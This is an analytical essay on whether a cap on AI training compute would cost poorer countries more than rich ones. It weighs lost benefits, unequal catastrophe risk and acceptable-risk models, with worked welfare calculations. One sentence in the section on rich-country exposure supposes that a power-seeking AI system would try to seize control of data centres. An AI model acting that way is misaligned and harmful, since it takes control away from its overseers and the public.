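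Some tools get around these obstacles. The Nuru app diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph and runs on a phone without a connection. The Ask Viamo Anything service answers questions over an ordinary voice call, so its users don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. Nuru uses a small model built for one task, which no proposed cap would prevent. Ask Viamo Anything relies on a large model in a data centre, so its answers could improve as models get better, but a strict cap would stop those improvements. Adoption data alone therefore aren't enough to determine how much a poor country would lose.

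### What trials in Africa have found

Forecasts depend on assumptions about what AI does for its users. A few trials in African schools, clinics and businesses have measured this directly.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Nigeria that let randomly chosen secondary-school students practise English after school with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided the sessions. After six weeks, the participants scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the other students on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.23 higher on the English part. Schindler and colleagues equate the gain to roughly two years of schooling, a figure that is large partly because students there normally learn little in a year. In English, the gain would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The other students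 got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of additional hours with a teacher.

A maths tutor called Rori had similarly encouraging results in Ghana. Students used it by text message for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. According to the World Bank, a randomised trial found that they gained about an extra year of learning, at a cost of around $5 each. However, Rori mostly delivers lessons scripted by people, so it is weak evidence for the value of more capable AI.

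Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool that uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' decisions during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits, some with clinicians who had the tool and some with clinicians who didn't. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. But the team found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later said they felt better. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so detecting lives saved would require a very large study or one with sicker patients.

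The least encouraging result comes from a trial with 640 Kenyan small-business owners. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), gave some of them a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no average effect on revenue and profit. Owners who had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The struggling owners asked about harder problems, and the World Bank attributes the difference to stronger owners being better at choosing and applying the advice. If this happened across whole economies, AI would widen gaps within poorer countries as well as between countries.

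These trials tested models that already existed, so they show the value of adopting AI, not of raising a cap. Estimating the losses from a cap would require comparing an older model with a newer one in the same classroom or clinic, and none of the trials did that. A better model might have warned the struggling Kenyan business owners against bad ideas, but they might also have picked the wrong advice from it.

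The Nigerian and Kenyan business trials give some evidence of what an earlier cap would have prevented. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the ceiling proposed by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. If that ceiling had been in force in 2022, nobody could have trained GPT-4. The students would have missed out on their gains, unless a smaller model could have taught them just as well.

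### Countries that build models and chips

The forecasts above mostly count people as users of AI. Some countries would also lose as producers, and their losses could begin as soon as a cap was announced.

The United States has the most at stake. According to the World Bank, its largest AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Some of that money would still be useful under a cap, because companies also use these data centres to serve customers and investors could redirect some of the spending. The loss would be the profit they expected from better models, plus the value lost when equipment and skills have no equally good use. American shareholders would bear much of this loss, along with pension savers in other countries who own the same shares.

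China has its own frontier companies and would lose in the same way, but it might mind less if the cap also held back American competitors. The smaller chip-making economies would also lose, without that offsetting benefit. Taiwan has TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, which make the memory that AI chips need, and the Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print the chips. Much of these companies' value comes from the kind of chip research that the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban. Unlike the United States and China, these economies would have no veto over changes to the rules. Taiwan could easily have the largest producer losses relative to the size of its economy.

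Poorer countries also produce AI hardware. About half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems come from developing countries, chiefly China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, in that order. Malaysia has assembled chips for decades and is now trying to design them. In 2025, a Malaysian company launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip. A research ban could stop that effort. These countries might lose more from a fall in orders than from having less capable AI in their own offices, and a forecast based only on how many of their workers use AI would leave out the lost orders.

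In some countries a cap might protect jobs. India and the Philippines earn a lot from call centres and back-office work, which AI is increasingly able to do. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. But the World Bank also cites studies that suggest AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive. Under a cap, companies could still use existing models in place of some of these workers, but the cap might delay models that could replace the rest. That could benefit the workers even if their country's total income grew more slowly.

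This effect is probably small across developing countries as a whole. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The shares of jobs in which it could make people more productive are similar, at 16.2% and 18.7% respectively. The difference in forecast gains comes mostly from how many people would use AI.

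### Does a smaller loss hurt a poor country more?

Which countries would lose the most depends on how one measures loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rich country has an income of $50,000 per person and a poor one $2,500. Without a cap, AI would raise income by 10% in the rich country and 4% in the poor one, to $55,000 and $2,600. A very strict cap would prevent both gains entirely. The ratio between the two percentages falls between the ratios in the IMF and World Bank scenarios, though the percentages themselves are not forecasts.

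The rich country loses $5,000 per person, 50 times the poor country's loss of $100. It also loses a larger percentage of its income.

To compare how much such losses matter to people, economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less the richer its owner is. The curvature of utility measures how fast that value falls. Someone with a twentieth of the income values an extra dollar 20 times as much if the curvature is 1, and 20 × 20 = 400 times as much if it is 2. The rich country loses 50 times as many dollars, so its welfare loss should be about 50/20 = 2.5 times the poor country's with a curvature of 1, and about 50/400, or an eighth, with a curvature of 2.

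The exact figures differ slightly because a dollar's value changes as income rises. With a curvature of 1, welfare is the natural logarithm of income:

- Rich country: ln(55,000) − ln(50,000) = ln(1.10) = 0.0953
- Poor country: ln(2,600) − ln(2,500) = ln(1.04) = 0.0392

With a curvature of 2, welfare is minus one divided by income:

- Rich country: 1/50,000 − 1/55,000 = 0.00000182
- Poor country: 1/2,500 − 1/2,600 = 0.00001538

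| Measure of loss per head | Rich country | Poor country | Who loses more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 5,000 | 100 | Rich, 50 times |
| Welfare, curvature 1 | 0.0953 | 0.0392 | Rich, 2.4 times |
| Welfare, curvature 2 | 0.00000182 | 0.00001538 | Poor, 8.5 times |

The two welfare losses are equal at a curvature of about 1.3. A well-known estimate of the real figure, from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008), is 1.26, based on happiness surveys from more than 50 countries. At that value the rich country's loss is about a tenth larger, but curvature is measured too roughly to settle which loss is really larger. Other economists use values from 1 to 2 or more, so people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about which country a strict cap hurts most.

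The figures from Cerutti and colleagues give similar results. If the rich country gained 5.4% and the poor one 2.7%, the rich country's loss would be 40 times as large in dollars. Its welfare loss would be twice as large with a curvature of 1, but with a curvature of 2 the poor country's would be about 10 times as large. If Africa instead gained the 4% that Schindler and colleagues think possible, and rich countries gained no more than that, the poor country's welfare loss would be at least as large as the rich country's at any curvature of 1 or more.

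These comparisons are all per person, but poorer countries could still bear more of the total harm because far more people live there. The World Bank counts 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. Excluding China, which is a frontier state, these countries have nearly four people for every person in a high-income country. With a curvature of 1, a person's welfare loss depends only on the percentage they lose. If the example's 4% and 10% held on average, the total welfare loss would therefore be about one and a half times as large in the poorer countries, even though the average person there would lose less.

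Income measures also leave out lives lost because a medicine arrived late. Converting those deaths into dollars would introduce a bias against poor countries, because the usual methods put a higher value on a life where incomes are higher. If AI's main contribution to poor countries is better health, measures based on income will understate their losses from a cap.

The example assumes that the cap withholds the whole gain, but a poor country would probably keep a larger share of its gain than a rich one, because so much of it comes from existing models. With a curvature of 1, this would make the rich country's welfare loss even larger relative to the poor country's. With a curvature of 2, the poor country would have to keep about $88 of its $100 before its welfare loss fell to the level of the rich country's, because losing about $12 a year would hurt each of its citizens as much as losing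 $5,000 would hurt someone in the rich country.

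## Is the risk of catastrophe shared equally?

Human extinction would affect every country, but many of the dangers that motivate a cap would leave most people alive. Someone might use a model to engineer a pandemic, attackers might disable power grids and hospitals, or economies might collapse. Poorer countries have less money and fewer institutions to protect them from such events.

### Extinction and catastrophes that people survive

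Even extinction would not harm everyone equally. About half of all Africans are under 20, so the average African would lose more years of life than the average European. But this difference is small compared with the loss they would share, and it gives governments little reason to disagree about how much extinction risk to accept.

After a catastrophe that people survive, it also matters how well they can bear their losses. In the invented pair of countries from the previous section, suppose an economic collapse takes a fifth of income in both. The rich country falls from $50,000 per person to $40,000 and the poor one from $2,500 to $2,000. With a curvature of 1, the welfare loss per person is the same in both. With a curvature of 2, it is 20 times as large in the poor country:

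- Rich country: 1/40,000 − 1/50,000 = 0.000005
- Poor country: 1/2,000 − 1/2,500 = 0.0001

The rich country would have to lose about 83% of its income before its people were hurt as much.

The economic damage from Covid-19 gives some idea of how unequal the harm from a catastrophe can be. The World Bank's *Poverty and Shared Prosperity 2022* estimates that the number of people in extreme poverty rose by about 70 million in 2020. Very few of them can have been in rich countries, where hardly anyone lives close to the extreme poverty line.

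### What Covid-19 showed

Nobody has measured an AI catastrophe, but Covid-19 shows how a global shock affected countries at different income levels. The best measure of its toll is excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected from past trends. This measure includes people who died untested or because hospitals were full. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts the total at 22.1 million from 2020 to 2023, about three times the Covid deaths that governments reported. Nearly three-quarters of the excess deaths were in middle-income countries, 24% in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries.

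Most deaths were in poorer countries because most people live there, but high-income countries had a higher death rate. They have about 17% of the world's population and had 24% of the deaths, which is roughly 380 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 250 in low- and middle-income countries.

Age explains much of this, since 65% of the excess deaths were among people aged 65 or over and rich countries have older populations. When WHO adjusted for age, the rates rose considerably for low- and lower-middle-income countries and fell for richer ones. Poorer countries therefore did worse than expected for such young populations. WHO suggests that weaker health systems and slower public health measures may be the reason.

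*Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a meta-analysis covering 79 countries, found average excess mortality about twice as high in upper-middle-income countries as in high-income ones. Because the countries differed so much, its method gives small and large countries nearly equal weight. Unlike the WHO's per-head figures, its averages therefore describe a typical country rather than a typical person.

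| Measure of excess deaths | High-income countries | Poorer countries | Who did worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, 2020–23 (WHO) | 5.3 million | 16.8 million | Poorer |
| Per 100,000 people, 2020–23 (from WHO figures) | About 380 | About 250 | Rich |
| Per 100,000, average country (*Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*) | 76 | 133 in lower-middle-income, 150 in upper-middle-income | Poorer |

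The countries in each income group also change over time. PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* reported an earlier WHO estimate that high-income countries had only 15% of the excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The share has since risen to 24%, partly because the World Bank reclassified Russia as a high-income country in 2024. Russia had 1.07 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022). Counting Russia in its previous income group would narrow the gap in deaths per head but would not close it.

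Income was far from the only factor. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that deaths were 97% above the expected level in Peru but only 8% above it in the WHO's African region. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* lists Bulgaria and Lesotho, whose economies have little in common, as the worst-hit countries over the same two years.

The low African figure is also very uncertain. Only 6 of the region's 47 countries had monthly death counts for the pandemic, so Msemburi and colleagues had to estimate most of the rest with a statistical model. The estimates are least reliable for the poorest income group.

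An engineered virus could kill many young adults, as the influenza of 1918–20 did. The toll of that pandemic was also much more unequal between rich and poor countries than that of Covid-19. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), Murray, Lopez and colleagues applied the 1918–20 death rates to the population of 2004 and estimated that a similar virus would kill 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. Those countries had roughly four-fifths of the world's people, so the risk per head would have been about six times as high as in rich countries. The estimate assumes that the relationship between income and death rates has not changed since 1920. Antibiotics and better nutrition may have weakened it, but Covid-19 was too mild to show on its own what an engineered pandemic could do to poorer countries.

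### The wait for vaccines

Covid-19 vaccines reached poorer countries late. Britain began its vaccination campaign on 8 December 2020. Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, on 24 February 2021. The early shipments were small, so the eleven weeks between those dates understate the delay. According to Our World in Data, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021, compared with about three-quarters in high-income countries.

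Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, used an epidemic model to estimate how the delay affected deaths. COVAX had aimed to cover 20% of each country's population by the end of 2021. Vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had reached that target, and more than twice as many if every one had reached WHO's target of 40%. Limited supply was one obstacle, but some countries also struggled to deliver the doses they had.

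AI might speed up vaccine design, but that would not get doses to poorer countries first. In a worse pandemic, governments that host vaccine factories would probably be even more reluctant to export doses before vaccinating their own citizens. Countries without factories would then wait while a deadlier disease spread.

### How well could poorer countries defend themselves?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes efforts to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from shocks, as "uneven and largely untested". Its examples of defences against a biological attack include screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop anyone from buying a dangerous sequence. Screening in any country protects people everywhere. Other defences, such as networks that detect outbreaks early and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, mainly help the country that has them.

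Low-income countries are particularly weak at early detection. Between 2019 and 2023, 91% of high-income countries sent WHO data on causes of death, but only 8% of low-income countries did. A country that doesn't know what its people normally die of may take longer to notice that they are dying of something new. The rest of the world would be slower to notice too, so rich countries have a selfish reason to help fix this.

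Health systems in many poor countries have also lost money since the pandemic. Aid for health was an estimated 30–40% lower in 2025 than in 2023, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zero for 52*. In a WHO survey covering 108 low- and lower-middle-income countries, 63% reported that health workers had lost jobs or pay because of the cuts.

The evidence on cyberattacks is mostly about how prepared people feel. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* asked 409 respondents in 57 countries about attacks on critical infrastructure. In Europe and North America, 15% lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. Respondents may misjudge their country's defences, and those in richer countries could be complacent.

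Costa Rica's experience supports the worry, though. In 2022, a ransomware gang disabled the finance ministry's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency. Costa Rica was then an upper-middle-income country with enough government services online for an attack to do serious damage. Many other countries are now reaching that level of digitization.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) goes further and calls the global South "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has less capacity to limit the harm. One reason the panel gives is that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in a small East African language. Government oversight is also weaker in developing countries, which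 average 27 on the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), a measure of how countries govern AI, compared with 55 for developed countries. But the index covers rules and policies, so a country could score well and still lack people who can restore its power grid.

### Could rich countries be hit harder?

An attack on computers does less damage where people rely on them less. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites a figure of 27% for the share of people in low-income countries with internet access. A village that pumps its own water and trades in cash could keep going through a computer failure that would stop a modern city within days. Subsistence farmers might also cope better with a collapse of world trade, unless they depended on imported fertiliser or medicine.

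Rich countries also have more of the likely targets. Criminals look for victims with money, and a hostile state would probably attack a rival's banks, army or AI companies before anything in a poor country. An AI system trying to gain power would presumably try to control data centres. The UN panel reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else.

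Mass unemployment could also start in rich countries, because the World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about three times as large a share of jobs there as in poor countries. But rich countries' governments can pay unemployment benefits to far more of the people affected.

These are good reasons to expect rich countries to suffer more from some attacks, but they are weaker than they first appear because the damage may spread well beyond the target. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it also crippled Maersk, a Danish shipping company that handles trade for much of the world. An attack on American data centres could similarly cut off a hospital in Nairobi that used them. Countries with low internet use can also depend heavily on a few systems. Where most people pay by mobile phone through one company, its failure could stop a large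 part of the economy even if few customers go online.

If AI makes attacks cheap enough, criminals may be able to attack everyone at once instead of choosing between rich targets and easy ones. A country's defences would then matter more than its wealth. Poorer countries may therefore be safer from carefully aimed attacks but in more danger from indiscriminate ones, and nobody has good evidence on which kind will be more common.

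### Who creates the risk, and who bears it?

A country's exposure to a catastrophe does not depend on its responsibility for one. According to the United Nations panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The two frontier states produced 88% of the models but have only about a fifth of the world's people. If one of those models caused human extinction, nearly four out of five victims would live outside those two countries.

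Frontier states have an incentive to accept too much risk because they would get most of the benefits and suffer only part of the harm. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If a training run carried a small chance of a catastrophe that was equally deadly everywhere, an American government that cared only about its own citizens would count about one in every 24 expected deaths, and a Chinese government with the same priorities would count about one in six. Both would also expect a strategic advantage and most of the profit from their own companies' models. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost, and they expect people to cause too much of it unless somebody makes them pay or stops them.

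Frontier states have reason to avoid human extinction, because their own citizens would die too. They have less reason to avoid a catastrophe they could survive, especially if they expect to be better protected than other countries. A frontier state might, for example, accept a model that made pandemics somewhat more likely because it expected to get vaccines first.

Most of the world has little influence over these choices. The panel cites a United Nations estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, asked at a UN debate in September 2026 who designs AI and who bears its risks. Whether it is unfair to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it is a separate question from the size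 of the risk.

Still, other countries can affect the risk. Once a company has published a model's weights, people anywhere can remove its safeguards and misuse it, so some responsibility for an attack would lie with the attackers and with governments that failed to stop them. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argues that building a dangerous system could even depend on a developing country, for example if developers had to train a model on that country's physical surroundings. That may give a few governments some leverage, but it doesn't make them as responsible as the states whose companies build the models.

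### When would a loose cap cost poorer countries more?

How equally the risk is shared depends on how much of it comes from extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that a loose cap brings some chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills 1% of people in rich countries and 3% in poorer ones. The table shows each person's total risk of death, ignoring the small chance that both happen.

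| Chance of extinction | Risk in a rich country | Risk in a poorer country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| None | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.0 |

If the chance of extinction is 2%, people in richer and poorer countries face nearly equal risks, even though the survivable catastrophe is three times as deadly in poorer countries. If the chance is 0.1%, people in poorer countries face more than twice the risk. So two people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether a loose cap is especially bad for poorer countries, because one thinks extinction is more likely.

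The level of the cap could also change the mix of risks. If Aguirre is right that a hard cap would prevent a runaway to superintelligence more reliably than it would prevent lesser disruptions, most of the risk left under his cap would be of survivable catastrophes. Without a cap, extinction would make up more of the total risk, and the risk would be shared more evenly.

The common view that all countries share the risk equally is therefore right about extinction, but poorer countries would probably suffer more from a severe pandemic or an economic collapse. The evidence on cyberattacks is mixed. If most of the danger comes from catastrophes that humanity would survive, a cap that is too loose may harm poorer countries more than rich ones, as might a cap that is too strict.

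## Do poorer countries have reason to want a higher cap?

Extra income matters more to people who have little, so people in poorer countries could reasonably accept a bigger risk to get it. This gives their governments a reason to want a higher cap than rich countries do, even if a catastrophe would kill everyone. But poorer countries may also get a smaller share of the gains, which makes the risk less worth taking. In the two-country example, AI raises the rich country's income by 10%, and the poor country should want a higher cap than the rich country only if AI would raise its own income by at least 4.9%. The example assumes a gain of 4%, so the poor country should be slightly more cautious than the rich one, though different assumptions could easily change this result.

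### The largest risk worth taking

Suppose that raising a cap would permanently increase a country's income by a fraction g, but would also bring a one-off chance p that everyone dies. Whether the country should accept that risk depends on how much its people value being alive compared with being richer. Economists express the value of a year of life, v, as a multiple of what an average person spends in a year.

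*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) puts v at about 6 for the United States. Americans' choices about small risks of death imply a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the average consumption of $40,000.

Take a curvature of 1 and count death as zero. A year at the old income is then worth v, and a year at the higher income is worth v + ln(1 + g). The country should accept the risk if

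(1 − p) × (v + ln(1 + g)) > v,

so the largest risk it should accept is

p = ln(1 + g) / (v + ln(1 + g)).

The number of years people have left does not affect the result, because they would enjoy the gain for exactly as long as they would otherwise have lived.

With a curvature of 1, v falls by the logarithm of the income ratio. The poor country's income is a twentieth of the rich country's, and ln 20 is about 3, so the poor country's v is 6 − 3 = 3. Its v is lower because people who are short of food and medicine can't afford to give up as many years' worth of spending for safety, not because their lives matter less.

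| Country | v | Income gain | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 6 | 10% | 1.6% |
| Poor, with the same percentage gain | 3 | 10% | 3.1% |
| Poor, with the gain in the example | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |

Poverty alone would raise the risk that the poor country tolerates from 1.6% to 3.1%, but the country's smaller gain cuts that tolerance by more than half. The two effects would cancel if the poor country gained about 4.9%, and both countries would then accept a 1.6% risk.

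Suppose that raising a cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP would produce the gains in the example and a 1.4% chance of extinction. The rich country should vote for the change and the poor one against it. If both countries would gain 10% and the risk were 2%, the poor country should vote for the change and the rich one against it. Neither should accept a 5% risk for gains of this size, because income would have to rise by 37% in the rich country and 17% in the poor one to justify it.

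### What the forecasts imply

The table compares the forecasts by Cerutti and colleagues, Schindler and colleagues, and the World Bank with the rule that a poor country needs about half the rich country's percentage gain. It keeps the example's incomes and changes only the gains.

| Forecast | Rich gain | Poor gain | Rich country accepts | Poor country accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case (United States and low-income countries) | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.87% | 0.88% |
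| World Bank, optimistic scenario over ten years | 26% | 8% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Same American gain, with Schindler and colleagues' high estimate for Africa | 5.4% | 4% | 0.87% | 1.3% |
| Same American gain, with their low estimate for Africa | 5.4% | 0.4% | 0.87% | 0.13% |

The IMF's global forecast is almost exactly on the dividing line. With the World Bank's figures, the poor country is more cautious than the rich one, and the two estimates for Africa support opposite conclusions. The poor country's best position on a cap therefore depends on whether its farms and firms will adopt AI.

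These figures probably overstate how much risk either country should accept, especially the poor one, because existing models would provide part of the gain even under a strict cap. If half of the poor country's 4% would come anyway, it should accept a risk of only about 0.6% to get the rest. It would also tolerate less risk of a survivable catastrophe that killed a larger share of its people than of the rich country's.

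### Safety as a luxury good

Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. In an earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones argued that safety can be a luxury good. A rich person who already has a car gets little from a second one, but still gets a great deal from another year of life. A richer society may therefore have reason to slow growth, or to direct research towards saving lives. This is why v in the formula is 3 for the poor country and 6 for the rich one.

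How quickly v rises depends on curvature, and here the example's tidy result starts to come apart. With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is

v = 7c − 1,

where c is income as a fraction of the rich country's. Jones chooses the 7 so that v equals 6 for an average American. For the poor country, c is 1/20, so v = 0.35 − 1 = −0.65. Taken literally, people there would be better off dead, and they should accept any risk at all for a chance of higher income. The same would be true of everyone with an income below a seventh of the rich country's, or about $7,100. That would include several billion people, most of whom plainly want to go on living.

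The problem arises at curvatures well below 2. The table repeats the calculation with Layard, Mayraz and Nickell's estimate of 1.26, again setting v to 6 in the rich country.

| Curvature | v in the poor country | Poor country accepts, for a 4% gain | Rich country accepts, for a 10% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 1.26 | 0.67 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | −0.65 | No sensible answer | 1.5% |

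At a curvature of 1.26, the poor country should accept more than three times as much risk as the rich one, even though it gains less. A curvature of just 1.04 is enough to make their risk tolerances equal, and above about 1.42, lives in the poor country have a negative value in the model. No one can measure curvature precisely enough to tell 1 from 1.04, so the model can't establish whether poorer countries should want a lower cap or a higher one.

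The model fails because it takes one number from American behaviour and applies it to people with a twentieth of the income. Measuring v directly, from what people in poorer countries give up to avoid danger, would be better. If a year of life there is worth more than about 2.5 years of consumption, the poor country in the example should be the more cautious of the two, and if it is worth less, the bolder. With v measured this way, curvature would hardly matter for gains this small.

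### Very large gains

Many people who oppose a strict cap expect far more from AI than a 10% rise in income. Jones considers a technology that raises growth to 10% a year, five times the historical American rate, but carries a fixed risk of extinction in each year of use. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

If the annual risk is 1%, that ratio is 10. With a curvature of 1, Americans should run the technology for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is below the American v of 6, so they should not start.

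Jones does not calculate the poor country's case, but the same rule gives a very different answer there. With a v of 3 and a curvature of 1, the poor country should run the technology for about 20 years at an annual risk of 2%. Its income would grow to roughly $18,400, and over that time it would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, which the rich country would refuse. Jones does remark that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, should be more willing to take such gambles.

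But this assumes that the poor country's growth also reaches 10%. If it reached only 4%, the ratio would be 2, below the country's v of 3, and the poor country should refuse too. It would need growth of at least 6% a year for starting to make sense, however large the boom was elsewhere.

Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent move from 2% growth to 10%. It is 35% with a curvature barely above 1, 4.9% with a curvature of 2, and 1.9% with a curvature of 3. At a curvature of 2, even infinite income delivered at once would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better off money can make anyone.

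Longer lives can justify more risk than higher incomes can. If AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. A gain in health can outweigh everything else in the calculation because an extra year of life doesn't lose value in the way an extra dollar does, and people can weigh it directly against the years a catastrophe would take from them. Two more years for someone who expects to live another 40 would justify a risk of 4.8% in any country, rich or poor, which is three times what the rich country should accept for its 10% income gain. If medicine were the main thing poorer countries lost under a strict cap, they would have a much better case for raising it than the income figures suggest, provided that the medicine would reach them and that developing it required models above the cap.

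### A planner who accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion. P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and handing the economy to an AI that might either raise growth to 30% a year or kill everyone immediately. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

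With a curvature of 1, the planner should accept a 45% risk of extinction. With 1.5, the acceptable risk falls to 0.28%, and with 2 to about 0.001%. (The text has 0.0028% for a curvature of 1.5, but the table of probabilities shows 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) The two economists think a curvature above 1 is realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on making AI safe.

The results for higher curvature are so low partly because the planner starts from such high consumption. The table implies that consumption begins at around 47,000 times the bare minimum for survival, far above the level in any country. With a curvature of 2, people at that level already have 99.998% of all the wellbeing that income could ever give them, so they would accept almost no risk to get richer.

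The answer changes with a more realistic minimum. Suppose people need $500 a year to survive, so the rich country starts at 100 times the minimum and the poor one at 5 times. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 30% in both countries, the rich country should accept a risk of about 0.5% and the poor one about 11%. This avoids the absurd result that poor people would be better off dead, but it makes a year of life in the rich country worth 99 years of consumption, when American behaviour suggests about 6. A curvature of 2 can therefore fit either country, but not both at once.

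Still, Jones agrees with Growiec and Prettner on the direction of the effect. If the value of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, those who already have plenty should be very cautious, and rich countries should be much more cautious than poor ones. Growiec and Prettner model one planner for all of humanity, so their tiny figures reflect a rich person's priorities and do not show that a poor country should be equally careful.

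### Should the poor want superintelligence sooner?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most direct argument that poorer countries should want a higher cap. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting makes the surgery safer, but some patients die before they get it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might find ways to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

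In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk of extinction below 97%. Bostrom goes on to add discounting, diminishing returns to longer life and progress in safety research. These changes often favour a delay, but usually one of a few years at most.

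The best time to launch differs between people. Old or ill people have less time to wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster.

According to Bostrom, the average person in a poor country has fewer years left in which to wait than the average person in a rich country, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and he says the difference in age only partly offsets this.

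He leaves out the question of who would get the benefits, which decided the two-country example. He writes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but puts this outside the scope of the paper. Under his main assumption, only extreme inequality would undo the argument. If only one person in a hundred in a poor country received the treatment, average life expectancy there would still rise from 40 years to nearly 54, enough to justify a 25% risk. But if the treatment added only 20 years of life and reached one person in ten, the acceptable risk would fall to 4.8%. The argument depends mostly on the 1,400 years, and nobody knows whether any technology could make that possible.

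Bostrom is also discussing a slightly different policy from a training cap. He would have developers move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then perhaps pause for months or a few years to test it before wide use. He thinks researchers would learn far more about safety from the real system than from weaker ones. A strict training cap is close to the opposite of what he recommends, because it would stop developers from ever reaching that stage. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says a full judgment would need to consider other factors.

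### Future generations, and people who get nothing

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper. He points out that many people care about what happens to humanity after their deaths, and that Bostrom's earlier work put great weight on future generations.

If a country must choose between AI now and AI never, counting future people doesn't change the acceptable risk, because they would share the income gain as well as the danger. Counting them does lower the acceptable risk if a cap only postpones the gain. Suppose a cap delays AI's benefits by ten years, after which people can have them safely. Someone who counts the next 40 years should accept a quarter of the earlier risk, or 0.39% in the rich country and 0.32% in the poor one. Someone who counts the next thousand years should accept only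 0.016% and 0.013%. The case for a higher cap is therefore weaker for anyone who cares about the distant future and trusts governments to raise the cap later.

Health gains can also reverse this. Jones finds that if AI permanently halved death rates, a society that cared a lot about the future should accept a one-off existential risk of over 90%, since every later generation would live longer. This again assumes that the alternative is never having the technology. Very few people would accept that risk, which is a reason to doubt that adding up years of life captures what they care about.

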